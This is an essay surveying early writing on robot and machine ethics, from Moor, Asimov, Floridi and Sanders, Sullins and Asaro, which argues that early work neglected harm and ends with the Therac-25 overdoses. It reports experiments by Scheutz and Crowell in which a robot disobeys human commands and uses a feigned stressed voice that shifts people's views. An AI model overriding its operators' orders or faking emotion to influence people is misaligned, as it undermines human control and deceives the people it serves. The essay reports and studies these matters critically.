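# Harm caused by autonomous machines and its neglect beside the question of machine morality

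## The question of harm and the question of moral behaviour

An autonomous machine is a robot or software system that selects and carries out actions without a human directing each step. Examples include a vacuum cleaner that finds its own way round a room, a driverless car, and a program that acts on a computer network by itself. Since about 2000, philosophers and computer scientists have written a good deal about the ethics of such machines. Some of this work concerns what the machines might do to people, but much of it concerns whether a machine could behave morally, meaning that it could work out the right thing to do in a given case and then do it.

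A care robot shows how these two concerns differ. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Matthias Scheutz imagines a robot in the home of a patient who can barely move. The robot prepares food, checks that the patient takes the required medicine and alerts a remote supervisor if the patient's health gets worse. It must consult the supervisor before giving any medication. One morning, after a very bad night, the patient is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot repeatedly fails to reach the supervisor, perhaps because the wireless connection is down. It must either break the rule by giving the drug or leave the patient in pain.

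A robot caring for a patient could give the wrong drug, give the right drug twice, or miss signs that the patient is getting worse. An engineer could investigate each of these possible harms by looking at sensors, dose limits and network coverage, without settling whether the robot understands anything.

The difficulty in deciding rightly is how the robot should weigh the reasons for and against acting, such as how much the duty to consult should count against the pain. Scheutz designed his example to raise this difficulty. He stipulates that the painkiller would have no medical side effects, which rules out an overdose or a bad reaction and leaves the pain itself as the only harm. He says that a human carer's decision would probably depend on how severe the pain was, how much empathy the carer felt, and whether the carer was willing to ignore strict orders and able to justify doing so afterwards.

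### Machines, agents and two kinds of ethics

Autonomy comes in degrees. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, in their edited collection *Machine Ethics* (2011), count a machine as autonomous if a substantial portion of its behaviour needs no human causal intervention once its designers have finished. They compare an ordinary vacuum cleaner, which a person steers, with a Roomba, which roams by itself. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) defines autonomous systems more narrowly, as those that embody artificial intelligence and machine learning and act independently of direct human control. A cleaning robot that follows a few fixed rules would meet the Andersons' definition but might not meet Porter's.

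An autonomous machine does not need a body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* uses "robot" only for physical machines that sense their surroundings and exert force on them, whereas artificial intelligence can consist entirely of software. The typical industrial robot follows a complete script with very little sensing, so it has hardly any autonomy, but its arm can still injure people.

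A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and, on most accounts, can be held responsible for what it does. An artificial moral agent is a machine that makes its own moral judgements, or was designed to. The Andersons separate doing the right thing from being responsible for it. They accept that responsibility requires intentions and free will in some sense, and that it would be hard to show that a machine has either. But they think a machine without them could still take the correct action in a dilemma and justify it by citing an acceptable principle.

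Machine ethics studies whether machines can behave in morally acceptable ways and how to make them do so. Its founders distinguished it from the older field of computer ethics, which deals mainly with how people use computers. Computer ethics treats a machine as a tool, and a person is always responsible for using it properly. Anderson and Anderson propose developing ethics for the machines themselves. In their approach, designers give a machine ethical principles, or a procedure for resolving dilemmas, and the machine makes its own ethical decisions. Susan Leigh Anderson describes creating autonomous ethical machines as the field's ultimate goal.

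The practical argument for that goal is that people would like to hand over jobs that are dangerous or unpleasant, or for which there are too few workers. They gain little if someone must supervise the machine's every move, yet no one would feel comfortable leaving it unsupervised without ethical safeguards. The safeguards therefore have to be built into the machine. This argument is persuasive, but it leaves open whether a safeguard has to be moral reasoning or could be something like a lock on the medicine drawer.

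Anderson and Anderson give an example of the simpler sort. A bank's cash machine could harm a customer by paying the customer's money to somebody else. Its designers can anticipate what it might do, so they can build in protections fairly easily. An eldercare robot will meet situations that its designers did not foresee, so the Andersons want it to weigh the ethically significant factors itself. But some contributors to their collection are uncomfortable with letting machines make ethical decisions at all.

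Robot ethics is the wider study of moral questions about robots, including how people design, use and treat them. Writers do not use these labels consistently. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, used "robot ethics" for what the Andersons call machine ethics, and said he was not committed to any particular term.

### Moor's four kinds of agent

Moor also distinguished four kinds of ethical agent, a classification that later writers on the subject keep returning to. He published it in 2006 and restated it in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007).

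An ethical impact agent is an agent whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is the robotic camel jockey used in Qatar, which reduced the need for slave boys to ride in races. The robot counts as an ethical impact agent because of its effect on the boys, even though it has no notion of slavery.

An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine, for example, checks that the customer has the funds and often limits daily withdrawals. The care robot's rule about consulting the supervisor is a similar safeguard, since its designers made the moral judgement and the robot carries it out.

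An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. In 2007 Moor considered such machines futuristic and took his examples from fiction, including Robby, the robot in the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*, who cannot kill a human even when ordered to.

The Andersons claimed to have a modest real case in EthEl, a prototype that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters the time for each dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, the greatest benefit expected from taking it, and how many hours it would take for that harm to occur or that benefit to be lost. As the hours pass, EthEl recalculates how far each option satisfies or violates three duties: to avoid harming the patient, promote the patient's welfare and respect the patient's autonomy. It issues a reminder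 when a principle learned from earlier medical cases favours one, and it notifies the doctor when a refusal has become serious enough. Harm is central to the calculation, but EthEl only compares the harms and benefits that the doctor has entered, so someone else has to find out what could hurt the patient.

A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality (having thoughts that are about things) and free will, which people usually attribute to one another. Moor's example is a normal adult human. He thought that whether a robot could ever be a full ethical agent was speculative, and that the field did not need to settle the question.

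Even machines at the bottom of this scale can cause harm. In Moor's account, any robot is potentially an ethical impact agent because its actions could harm or benefit people. Scheutz makes the same point with a coffeemaker, which benefits its owner but can also make coffee hot enough to burn. Safety features lower the risk without removing it. In one of his examples, a cat jumps onto a stationary robot vacuum cleaner, the cleaner starts up, and the frightened cat sprains its ankle jumping off. In another, a warehouse robot's obstacle-avoidance system causes an injury by making the robot stop just as a worker dashes past, so that the worker runs into it. Scheutz invented these cases but considers them likely enough, and the harm in them does not depend on whether the machine can reason about right and wrong.

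In *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, Wandmacher (2016) argues that Moor's weaker ethical agents are not agents at all. He may be right about the word, but the warehouse worker is bruised either way. We can examine what a machine does to people without first deciding what sort of agent it is, which is one reason to keep the question of harm separate from debates about consciousness and free will. Scholars still discuss Moor's classification, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

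Machine ethics has concentrated on explicit and full ethical agents. Moor acknowledged that impact agents and implicit agents matter ethically and are familiar in daily life, but he considered explicit agents more central and recommended them as the paradigm for the field. He kept that preference in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), a plainer version of the earlier paper. There he argued that full ethical agents were too ambitious a goal for the time being, but that stopping at implicit agents was "to be content with too little". Most of the objections he then answered concerned minds, such as whether a robot without consciousness, free will or empathy could do ethics at all.

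Moor suggested testing such robots by comparing their decisions with human judgements about what they should do, or by asking them to justify their decisions. He thought the justifications would be the more convincing evidence. Both are sensible tests of moral competence, but neither would measure how many patients the robots had hurt.

Scheutz also favours explicit agents, but he starts from harm. He argues that designers cannot foresee every way people will use a robot, so robots will injure people despite the standard precautions. Short of a ban on autonomous robots, which he thinks unrealistic, he says the only way to minimise the harm is to build robots that can recognise and resolve moral situations. If he is right that this is the only way, work on moral reasoning is also work on harm, and the two questions are much less separate than the care robot example suggested.

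### From Asimov's laws to the first meetings

The best-known rule for robots forbids them to harm people. In *A Question of Responsibility*, M. Mitchell Waldrop (1987) recounts how Isaac Asimov grew tired in 1940 of stories in which robots turn on their creators. He began to write about robots as engineered machines with three safeguards imprinted on their artificial brains. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the others.

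On a literal reading of these laws, the robot should give the patient the painkiller if untreated pain counts as harm. The instruction to consult the supervisor is an order, which the Second Law requires the robot to obey unless doing so would let the patient come to harm. Philosophers disagree, however, about what harm is.

The laws give bad results in other cases. Moor pointed out that the First Law might oblige a household robot to leave its owner and travel the world preventing harm to strangers, or to interfere with any plan that carried some risk. The Andersons' objection, in *Scientific American*, concerns harm to the robot. They date the laws to a 1942 short story and cite one from 1976 in which bullies order a robot to take itself apart. The robot has to obey, and it cannot defend itself without harming them.

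Readers have interpreted Asimov's laws in two ways. Waldrop describes them as engineering safeguards, the way one might describe the guard on a saw. Moor classifies Asimov's robots as explicit ethical agents because they consult principles before acting.

Waldrop's article also gave "machine ethics" its name. He argued that intelligent machines would embody values and purposes whether or not their programmers intended it, so people needed to think explicitly about those values. He suggested that perhaps they needed "a theory and practice of machine ethics" in the spirit of Asimov's laws. He was worried about what programmers put into machines, which is closer to Moor's implicit agents than to a machine that reasons for itself.

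Organised work had two beginnings some seventeen years later. One was the First International Symposium on Roboethics, held in Sanremo, Italy, in January 2004. The roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio probably coined "roboethics", a shorter name for robot ethics. The discussion centred on people's responsibilities, and the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui identified three positions in the two days of debate. Some participants saw robotics as purely technical and disclaimed any ethical responsibility, some cared about short-term questions such as compliance with existing conventions, and some looked to long-term questions such as the digital divide.

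The other beginning was in computer science, where the Andersons and their colleague Chris Armen presented "Towards Machine Ethics" at a workshop of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), also in 2004. In autumn 2005 the association held a symposium on machine ethics, the first meeting at which researchers considered how to add an ethical dimension to autonomous systems. The Andersons' 2011 collection grew out of that symposium.

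### The claim about neglect

These beginnings suggest the criticism that the first philosophers to write about autonomous machines gave less attention to the harm such machines might do than to whether the machines could behave morally. This criticism is about proportion, so a few passages that mention injury would not refute it. For example, Anderson and Anderson write that designers must take account of any possibility that a machine could harm a human being, and the philosopher Peter Asaro held that preventing harm comes first.

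A fair test of how much attention an author gives harm has to look past the first mention of it. An author may cite the danger in an opening paragraph, as a reason to take the subject seriously, and then spend the rest of the paper on moral reasoning. Giving harm much attention means asking who is likely to get hurt, how and how badly, and what would prevent it.

The test also has to specify whose attention counts. Scheutz notes that much robotics research has aimed to make robots safe and reliable, with methods for avoiding collisions and detecting faults. Philosophers could have passed over a subject that engineers were already working on. Whether that would be neglect or a reasonable division of labour depends on whether the engineers' methods covered the harms that mattered.

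## What the first papers said about harm, 2004 to 2007

Between 2004 and 2007 a few philosophers and computer scientists published papers on whether machines could be moral agents and on the ethical problems that robots would bring. Peter Asaro argued most plainly that preventing harm should be the main aim of robot ethics. The others usually discussed harm while pursuing another question, most often what a machine needs to count as a moral agent.

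### Good and evil without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, both at Oxford, asked whether a machine could do good or evil without having a mind. The traditional approach was to ask whether an agent has mental states, feelings or emotions. Floridi and Sanders wanted to avoid that question and called their subject "mind-less morality".

Their argument starts from the way an observer describes a system. A level of abstraction is the set of features that the observer chooses to take into account. For a machine that dispenses medicine, a nurse might record only what it hands out and when, while its programmer would also look at the code. Floridi and Sanders hold that a thing is an agent only relative to such a level, and they set three conditions:

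- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which it moves from one state to another.

A dispenser would meet all three if it answered a patient's request, began its evening round without being prompted, and changed its own schedule after several missed doses.

A threshold on the observed features then defines morality. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it, regardless of anything the agent might think or want. The idea suits software best, because software's features are often numbers. Suppose the feature is the amount of a drug that a dispenser gives in a day, *d*, and the threshold is a maximum, *M*. The dispenser is good if *d* ≤ *M* every day, and evil if *d* > *M* on any day.

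The argument has three premises: a moral agent is anything that can act for good or evil, an observer can judge good and evil from the features visible at the chosen level, and some artificial agents act in ways that an observer can judge like this. It follows that an artificial agent can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. Floridi and Sanders accept that this enlarges the class of moral agents, and they are content to include animals and organisations too.

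This definition makes a machine's moral standing depend entirely on what it does, but it only sorts agents into good and evil. A dispenser that once exceeds the limit by a milligram counts as evil, and so does one that poisons a whole ward. Someone also has to choose *M* first, which means finding out how much of the drug is dangerous, and to whom. That work would tell us about harm, but the definition assumes it has already been done.

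Evil in this sense can also include harm to a program, because Floridi and Sanders count artificial agents among the moral patients, meaning the things that others can treat well or badly. They had already widened the idea of evil in *Artificial Evil* (2001), where they began with the traditional division between moral evil, which people cause, such as war and torture, and natural evil, such as earthquakes and disease. They thought autonomous agents in cyberspace had produced a new, hybrid kind.

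Their first premise was the most open to dispute. *Artificial agency, consciousness and the criteria for moral agency* sets out the more usual view that a machine is not a moral agent if it cannot answer for its actions, however much damage it does. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* replies to Floridi and Sanders by changing the level of abstraction. A program may look like an independent agent to a user, but its designer can see the table of rules that controls it. According to the paper, a program that cannot modify that table is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour.

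These objections concern status and blame. Andreas Matthias had also written about blame in 2004, describing a responsibility gap in which a machine causes harm and no human can fairly be held responsible.

### Robots as moral agents

John Sullins, a philosopher at Sonoma State University, followed Floridi and Sanders in requiring little for moral agency. His earlier paper, *Ethics and Artificial Life* (2005), was about attempts to model living systems by computer or to create new ones. This research can be "dry", running in software, or "wet", using biological material as a kind of computer. Sullins expected the wet research to give strong evidence that life is a set of computable functions that any medium could carry out. He thought this would draw the field into a fierce cultural dispute over biotechnology, which philosophers could help clarify.

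He thought artificial life would matter ethically even if it proved to be only a modelling technique. His abstract gives the examples of modelling moral systems and creating artificial moral agents, and does not mention injury to people. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel's *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, a later paper on artificial life, discusses what people might owe to artificial living systems, which is again a question about the systems' status.

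In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, Sullins (2006) began by observing that robots would affect people physically, emotionally and ethically, for better and for worse. He then asked whether a nurse's moral duties and rights would carry over to a robot doing the nurse's job. One possible answer is that the robot only looks like a moral participant because it resembles a person. Another is that the situation is partly moral but the robot lacks something it needs to be a full moral agent. Sullins argued that such situations are real moral situations.

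Sullins was arguing against a model of technology that consists of a user, a tool and a victim. When a person hurts someone with a tool, we blame the person. Sullins thought this model too simple for robots, which he compared with guide dogs. People breed and train guide dogs for human purposes, so in a broad sense the dogs are a technology, yet we praise the dog as well as the trainer. He conceded that no robot had a guide dog's mental abilities or was likely to have them soon, but he thought that some robots already had more in common with the dog than with a hammer. Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, disputes the analogy. The analogy is generous to robots, since few people doubt that a dog can feel or want things.

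Sullins's argument depends on denying that a moral agent must be a person or have free will in a strong sense. He discussed an experiment by Selmer Bringsjord with a robot called PERI, which could either hold a globe, representing a morally good act, or drop it, representing a bad one. Bringsjord pointed out that PERI's program determined which it did, and that adding a random element would leave the result to chance and still not make it the robot's free choice. Sullins replied that culture, education and brain chemistry shape human choices too, so if Bringsjord's standard rules out PERI as a moral agent, it also rules out people.

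He replaces free will with three requirements, each judged at a reasonable level of abstraction. The first is autonomy in the engineer's sense, meaning that no other agent or user directly controls the robot. The second is intentionality, meaning that the robot's behaviour is complex enough that an observer has to explain it by a disposition or "intention" to do good or harm, whether or not the robot really has intentions. The third is responsibility, which a robot shows when its behaviour makes sense only if we assume it has a duty to someone else. A care robot would qualify if we could explain what it did only by saying that it "believed" it had to look after its patients, even if that belief were only apparent.

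A robot that met all three requirements would be a moral agent. Sullins thought no available machine could do a nurse's job as a full moral agent, though he allowed that even modest robots were moral agents "of a sort" at some levels of abstraction. A robot with only autonomy and intentionality would still deserve moral consideration, so people would need a good reason to destroy it or inhibit its actions. The risk of injury to a patient would presumably be a good enough reason, but Sullins mentions the need for a reason as a protection for the robot.

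Sullins treats harm as evidence about the robot. He says that when a robot's independent agency causes harm or good "in a moral sense", we can say it has moral agency, although he adds that autonomy alone is not enough. He does not ask who would suffer the harm, how serious it would be or how to avoid it.

This focus left out the harm done with remotely controlled machines. He mentions armed robots, including the Predator drone, and suggests that distance from the fighting might make it easier for an operator to decide to hurt people. This danger is specific and has a plausible cause, but he leaves it to future work as "beyond the scope of this paper" because a remotely controlled machine is not a moral agent.

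Sullins returns to danger near the end, when he discusses partly capable robots in police work and war, whose decisions "could result in tragedies". He compares these robots to guard dogs. He says that the most important moral question is whether to own and operate one at all, and that most of the praise or blame belongs to the people who do. This advice is sensible and does not depend on his three requirements, since an owner could follow it without knowing whether the robot is a moral agent.

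Sullins reviews the unusual position that robots could be moral agents and humans are not. Joseph Emile Nadeau defended it in "Only Androids Can Be Ethical", a chapter published in 2006, some time after he wrote it. As Sullins reports the argument, an action is free if and only if the agent bases it on reasons the agent has fully thought out. Only an agent that runs on a strictly logical theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from premises by fixed rules, could meet that condition. Human brains have no such program, so if moral agency requires free will, humans are not moral agents. Engineers could build a robot with one, and that robot would be the first true moral agent on earth.

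Sullins suggests in a note that a person trained in logic has a theorem prover of sorts, so at least a few humans could act freely in Nadeau's sense. Another difficulty is that a theorem prover can reason perfectly from a false premise. If a robot's records gave the safe dose of a drug as ten times the true figure, the robot could think its reasons through completely, act freely in this sense and kill the patient. Harm to people is not part of the argument as Sullins gives it, and this kind of freedom would do little to prevent it.

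Deborah Johnson, who had long written on computer ethics, took the opposite view on agency in her 2006 paper "Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents". She argued that computer systems are not moral agents because they have no mental states, and that even if we credited them with some, they would lack the intentions to act that come from an agent's freedom. The reference lists in the papers by Floridi and Sanders, Sullins, Asaro, and Scheutz and Crowell include no work by a Johnson, so they don't show which work is cited elsewhere as "Johnson et al. 2004".

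Johnson distinguished computers from morally neutral things such as a falling rock, because people make and deploy computers on purpose, and the designer's purposes help to shape what a user does with them. She held that when someone acts by means of a computer, we should evaluate the designer, the machine and the user together. This would be useful in investigating an accident, because investigators would examine the design as well as the person at the controls. However, she reached this view through the same question about agency that occupied Sullins.

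### Asaro's case for putting harm first

Sullins's paper appeared in the December 2006 issue of the *International Review of Information Ethics*. The same issue carried Asaro's *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (2006), which set different priorities. Asaro wrote that a robot ethic should first prevent robots and other autonomous technologies from doing harm, and only then try to settle the moral status of robots or questions of moral theory. He also wanted it to stop people from unjustly escaping responsibility for what they do through machines.

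He distinguished three things that "ethics in robotics" might mean. The first is the ethics of people who act through or with robots, including robot designers. The second is the ethics of the robots themselves, which covers both the practical problem of making them behave well and the theoretical question of whether they could truly be ethical agents. The third is the ethical relations between people and robots, including whether it is right to build robotic soldiers and whether robots should have rights.

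Asaro thought a good framework should cover all three because a robot is part of a socio-technical system, which includes the machine and the people and organisations that build, run and regulate it. Studying only the robot or only the programmer would miss how responsibility is spread across the whole system.

The case for putting harm first rests on the state of the technology. True artificial moral agents looked very difficult to build for the foreseeable future, but robots were entering homes and offices, and armed forces were paying for weapons with more and more autonomy. These machines would go into use while people waited for philosophers to agree on what moral agency is. Asaro also warned that calling robots moral agents too early would let their makers and users blame the machine.

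He listed possible harms to people, to the robots themselves, to property, to the environment and to people's feelings. He admitted that it is not straightforward to say what preventing these harms would involve, and his answer depended on the machine. The simplest robots, like any other mass-produced goods, should just not pose serious risks. More complex ones would need safety control systems. Robots that interpret human actions and take part in social life would also need some social, emotional and moral intelligence.

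A robot vacuum cleaner might suck up jewellery or an important piece of paper, frighten the cat or trip somebody up, harms that Asaro considers relatively minor. A driverless car is far more dangerous and needs much better sensors and processors, but he still calls it "morally simplistic" because nobody should get hurt if it follows a good design suited to its surroundings. He thinks its designers need not apply any particular ethical theory, though they take over the driver's responsibility.

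Much depends here on the condition about good design. In Scheutz's invented warehouse accident, the robot's obstacle avoidance worked as intended and still injured a worker. If the design was therefore not good enough for a warehouse, "good design" comes close to meaning "design that hurts nobody", and the hard part is finding out what that is. Asaro's general point still holds, because finding out would take testing and observation, and a theory of moral agency would contribute very little.

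He took moral dilemmas more seriously in medicine, policing and war. A hospital robot that dispenses drugs could serve patients in order of arrival, but in an epidemic it might have to decide who needs a scarce drug most. If its designers build in the hospital's existing policy, the robot enforces the moral judgements behind that policy, and people should be able to challenge the robot as they would challenge the hospital.

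Robotic soldiers worried Asaro most. Armies wanted them mainly for fighting in cities, where enemies mix with friendly civilians and soldiers must constantly tell them apart. A robot would lack much of the background knowledge and moral sense that human soldiers use to do this, and Asaro thought designers would find these difficult to supply and were unlikely to succeed.

Asaro also addressed moral agency, placing it on a continuum to avoid a choice between mere tools and full moral agents. Amoral robots, at one end, are extensions of their users, like guns and cars. Robots with moral significance come next, and their decisions have serious consequences for people even if made by the equivalent of rolling dice. Robots with moral intelligence would apply values or principles given by their designers, and robots with dynamic moral intelligence could learn new ethical lessons or develop their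 own ethical systems. Full moral agency, at the far end, might require consciousness, self-awareness, the capacity to feel pain or fear death, and reflection on one's own moral judgements.

Asaro noted that children already have a middle position in law, since they cannot sign contracts and do not bear full responsibility for what they do. The continuum also has a practical advantage over a single test, because it makes even a robot that decides at random a subject for ethics if its decisions can greatly affect people.

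Asaro turned to the law for practical answers. A company whose product injures someone through poor design, bad manufacture or unintended side effects may have to pay damages, and he thought the same applied to existing mass-produced robots. Courts settle questions of responsibility even though people do not generally agree on a single moral theory. He also expected legal requirements to be the first thing that compelled engineers to build ethical robots.

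Asaro comes closer than the others to answering who might get hurt, how, how badly and what would prevent it. He names patients, civilians and householders as people who might be hurt, and offers design, safety controls and liability as remedies. He does not try to estimate how often or how severely robots were hurting people. The article is eight pages long, and he says he has no room for substantial solutions. It is best read as an argument for studying harm, with some good suggestions about where to begin.

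### A disobedient robot and a frightened voice

Matthias Scheutz and the psychologist Charles Crowell, then colleagues at the University of Notre Dame, tested robots with people in their laboratory. In *The Burden of Embodied Autonomy* (2007), they argued that people would treat robots differently from computers or cars because robots have bodies and make some decisions of their own. Two of their experiments raised the ethical questions of whether a robot may disobey a human command and whether it may use people's automatic reactions to get them to do something.

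Both experiments used an imaginary mission on another planet. In the first, a person and a robot had three minutes to gather information about rocks and send it to an orbiting spacecraft. The person gave the orders, and the robot had the only transmitter, which worked only in certain places. Those places shifted as the planet's magnetic field changed, and the robot could measure the field only where it stood.

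In the control condition, the robot always put obeying orders first. In the autonomy condition, if the team had not found a place to transmit after two minutes, the robot could disobey the person's commands to look for one. Five subjects did five tasks in each condition and then rated the robot on eleven questions, such as how well it followed commands and whether it acted as a team member.

The ratings showed no significant overall difference between the obedient and the disobedient robot. They varied from subject to subject (*F*(4, 90) = 2.949, *p* = .024), as did the subjects' preference between the two conditions (*F*(3, 90) = 2.774, *p* = .046). Scheutz and Crowell concluded that there might be no simple answer to how people see a robot's independent decisions.

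Five people provide weak evidence even for that. The degrees of freedom, the pairs of numbers in brackets, fit nine completed surveys of eleven answers each, but five subjects in two conditions should have completed ten. They also suggest that the analysis treated every answer as a separate observation, although each person gave many. With so few subjects, the lack of an overall difference is not good evidence that people accept disobedience.

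The second study, with 35 subjects, tested the robot's voice. Subjects had to guide the robot by speech to a place where it could transmit its data. After one minute the robot warned that its battery was low and that they had to hurry, and after two minutes it gave a similar warning. For some subjects its voice sounded stressed in the first warning and more stressed in the second, while for the rest it stayed the same. Before and after the task, subjects answered five questions about what robots should be like.

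How their answers changed depended on the voice (*F*(1, 310) = 4.05, *p* < .05). The clearest effect was on the view that robots should have their own goals and be somewhat autonomous. After the task, subjects who had heard the stressed voice agreed with this more than the control group did (*t*(56) = 2.66, *p* = .01). This analysis, too, seems to have counted each answer separately, 350 of them from 35 people, so the significance levels should be treated with some caution. If the effect is real, a change of tone lasting about two minutes affected how much independence people thought robots should have.

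Scheutz and Crowell recognized that the voice was troubling because it gave people the impression that the robot was stressed and afraid. The robot was arguably under stress in a limited sense, because its goals had become urgent, but it did not experience stress. They therefore judged such displays "to some extent deceptive" and asked whether robots should use them to advance their goals. The displays were tempting to use because Scheutz's group had found in related work that a suitable show of emotion helped teams finish the task faster.

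Scheutz and Crowell also considered what others might do with such findings. If people were more truthful with robots than with other people, someone would probably use robots to interrogate them. If people found robots more believable, companies would use robots to sell things. These harms have identifiable victims, and Scheutz and Crowell identified them by watching how people behaved around a machine, without first deciding whether it was a moral agent.

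But the experiments did not measure harm. The survey questions that Scheutz and Crowell list cover matters such as ease of control, cooperation and autonomy, but not whether the subjects felt misled or upset. In the first experiment, the worst that could happen on the mission was that the data would not arrive, so we can learn little from it about disobedience where someone could get hurt. Scheutz and Crowell had assumed that the university review board's approval meant their experiments were ethically sound, but they came to think that deeper issues lay behind the procedure.

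As a remedy, they returned to machine ethics. They wanted roboticists to build in mechanisms for ethical behaviour, perhaps modelled on Asimov's laws or using algorithms that learn what is permissible, once philosophers and lawyers had agreed on principles precise enough to implement. They also expected human-like robots to lead to arguments for robot rights that people would find hard to resist.

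In *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, Scheutz later called for a thorough investigation of the harm that social robots could do to people who become attached to them. One of his examples is a hacker who takes over a household robot and uses its owner's trust to sell products.

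## Whether harm was neglected, and why

Some early writers did consider harm. Asaro put it first, and Scheutz and Crowell worried about what people might do in response to a robot's frightened voice. Whether early writers as a group neglected harm depends on how typical these papers were. Sorting all the papers from one meeting of the period by main subject would give a rough answer.

### Sorting the early papers

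AAAI (2005) lists nineteen papers in the proceedings of its autumn 2005 symposium on machine ethics, not counting the preface. Twelve are mainly about building moral behaviour into machines, including choosing an ethical theory, programming it, and working out what moral reasoning consists of. Four are about moral status, meaning whether a machine can have duties, rights or a legal standing of its own. One is about danger to people. The other two, a discussion of social robots and a critical comparison of machine ethics with human ethics, fit none of these categories.

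The author sorted the papers mostly by title and abstract, and another reader could reasonably move several. "Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and Machine Metaethics", for example, is in the largest group but is also relevant to how people should treat robots. David Calverley's paper on the legal status of machines is easier to place because he drew on it for *Imagining a non-biological machine as a legal person* (2008).

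Selmer Bringsjord's "Ethical Robots: The Future Can Heed Us" is the one paper on danger. It rebuts a 2000 article in *Wired* by Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, who warned that intelligent machines could leave people with no future. Bringsjord proposed controlling robots with formal logic, so a stricter classification might move his paper to the largest group, leaving no papers on harm.

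Cloos's *The Utilibot Project* could loosely be counted as a second paper on harm. Cloos thought that robots doing chores in people's homes would need to act morally "with regard to human life and safety". His robot would follow utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being. One network of probabilities would model the people's health, another would model the state of the surroundings, and a third would add the robot's options and the value of their outcomes. A planning procedure would then look for the course of action that was best for human safety and well-being. Injury is central to this calculation, but the paper is a design for a decision-making machine, not a study of how people get hurt at home.

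Even on the generous count, only two of the nineteen papers are about harm. Others mention danger while discussing something else. Torrance, in *A Robust View of Machine Ethics*, sets out the position that only an organism capable of feeling can have moral claims on others or moral duties towards them, which rules out machines. He admits that some cases challenge this position, such as a computer system that decides each day whether a ski slope is safe enough to open. People might hold the system accountable for what happened to the skiers but would not hold a faulty cable car accountable, even though neither has interests of its own.

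Torrance uses the skiers to raise a question about accountability. He does not ask how the system might misjudge the snow, or who would be on the slope if it did. Near the end he says that designers will have to limit what robots can decide and do, but this is one of seven topics he has no space to consider properly. His references include works on resentment, biology and consciousness, but no study of an accident.

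The organisers' choices may account for some of the imbalance. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), in which he argued that intelligent machines threatened equality because they would end the roughly equal distribution of intelligence in society. The organisers rejected the paper but invited him to present a poster. In his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, he complained that the symposium lacked serious discussion of practical problems, such as nearly total unemployment. He also knew that the organisers had rejected another paper on such problems by a well-known writer on AI ethics.

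Hibbard was an interested party, and his account of the programme is not entirely reliable. He wrote that all but one of the papers on implementation worked in terms of logic, which seems inconsistent with Cloos's use of networks of probabilities. His own remedy was to regulate the motives that designers give to machines, so his paper was partly about moral behaviour too. If the organisers had accepted both papers, at most four of the twenty-one would have been about harm.

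The balance looks different in the wider field of robot ethics. The articles by Asaro and Sullins both come from *Ethics in Robotics* (2006), an issue of the *International Review of Information Ethics* (IRIE). Rafael Capurro and three co-editors began their editorial, *On IRIE Vol. 6* (2006), by describing how a spam filter had wrongly tagged some of the contributions as sexually discriminating and blocked them without alerting anyone. The editors corrected the error in time, but they asked who would have been responsible if the authors had been left out of the issue.

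*Roboethics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2006), in the same issue, called for an applied ethics to guide the people who design, manufacture and use robots. *Fundamental Issues in Social Robotics* (Duffy, 2006), also in the issue, mentioned the fear that machines would wipe out mankind once they crossed the boundary between man and machine, and then discussed what distinguishes the two. Asaro's article was about preventing harm and Sullins's was about moral agency, so none of the four was mainly about how to program a robot to reason morally.

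Four articles are too few to give a proportion. But roboticists were discussing the ethics of their own work elsewhere. Veruggio's *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap* reports on a workshop held in Genoa in early 2006 and compares robotics with nuclear physics, whose practitioners had already had to face the consequences of their research. The charge of neglect is therefore much more accurate for machine ethics in its first years than for everyone who wrote about robots.

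### Research on accidents and misuse

Other people had been studying harm caused by computers for years. In the best-known case, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed how a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three of them died from the overdoses. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the machine, and hospitals had installed eleven.

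The Therac-25 could treat a patient with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam about a hundred times stronger than usual at a metal target between the beam and the patient. The danger was that it might fire the strong beam when the target was out of the way. Earlier models had hardware interlocks, separate devices that physically prevent a dangerous combination of settings. AECL left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

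In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when the prescription called for electrons. She moved the cursor back and corrected it within a few seconds. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and during that time part of the program failed to register the correction, which left the machine with mismatched settings. The screen showed "Malfunction 54". Operators were used to minor faults, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired a second time. The patient should have received about 180 rads, but later estimates put the dose at between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later. In April the same fault injured another patient at the hospital, who died within weeks.

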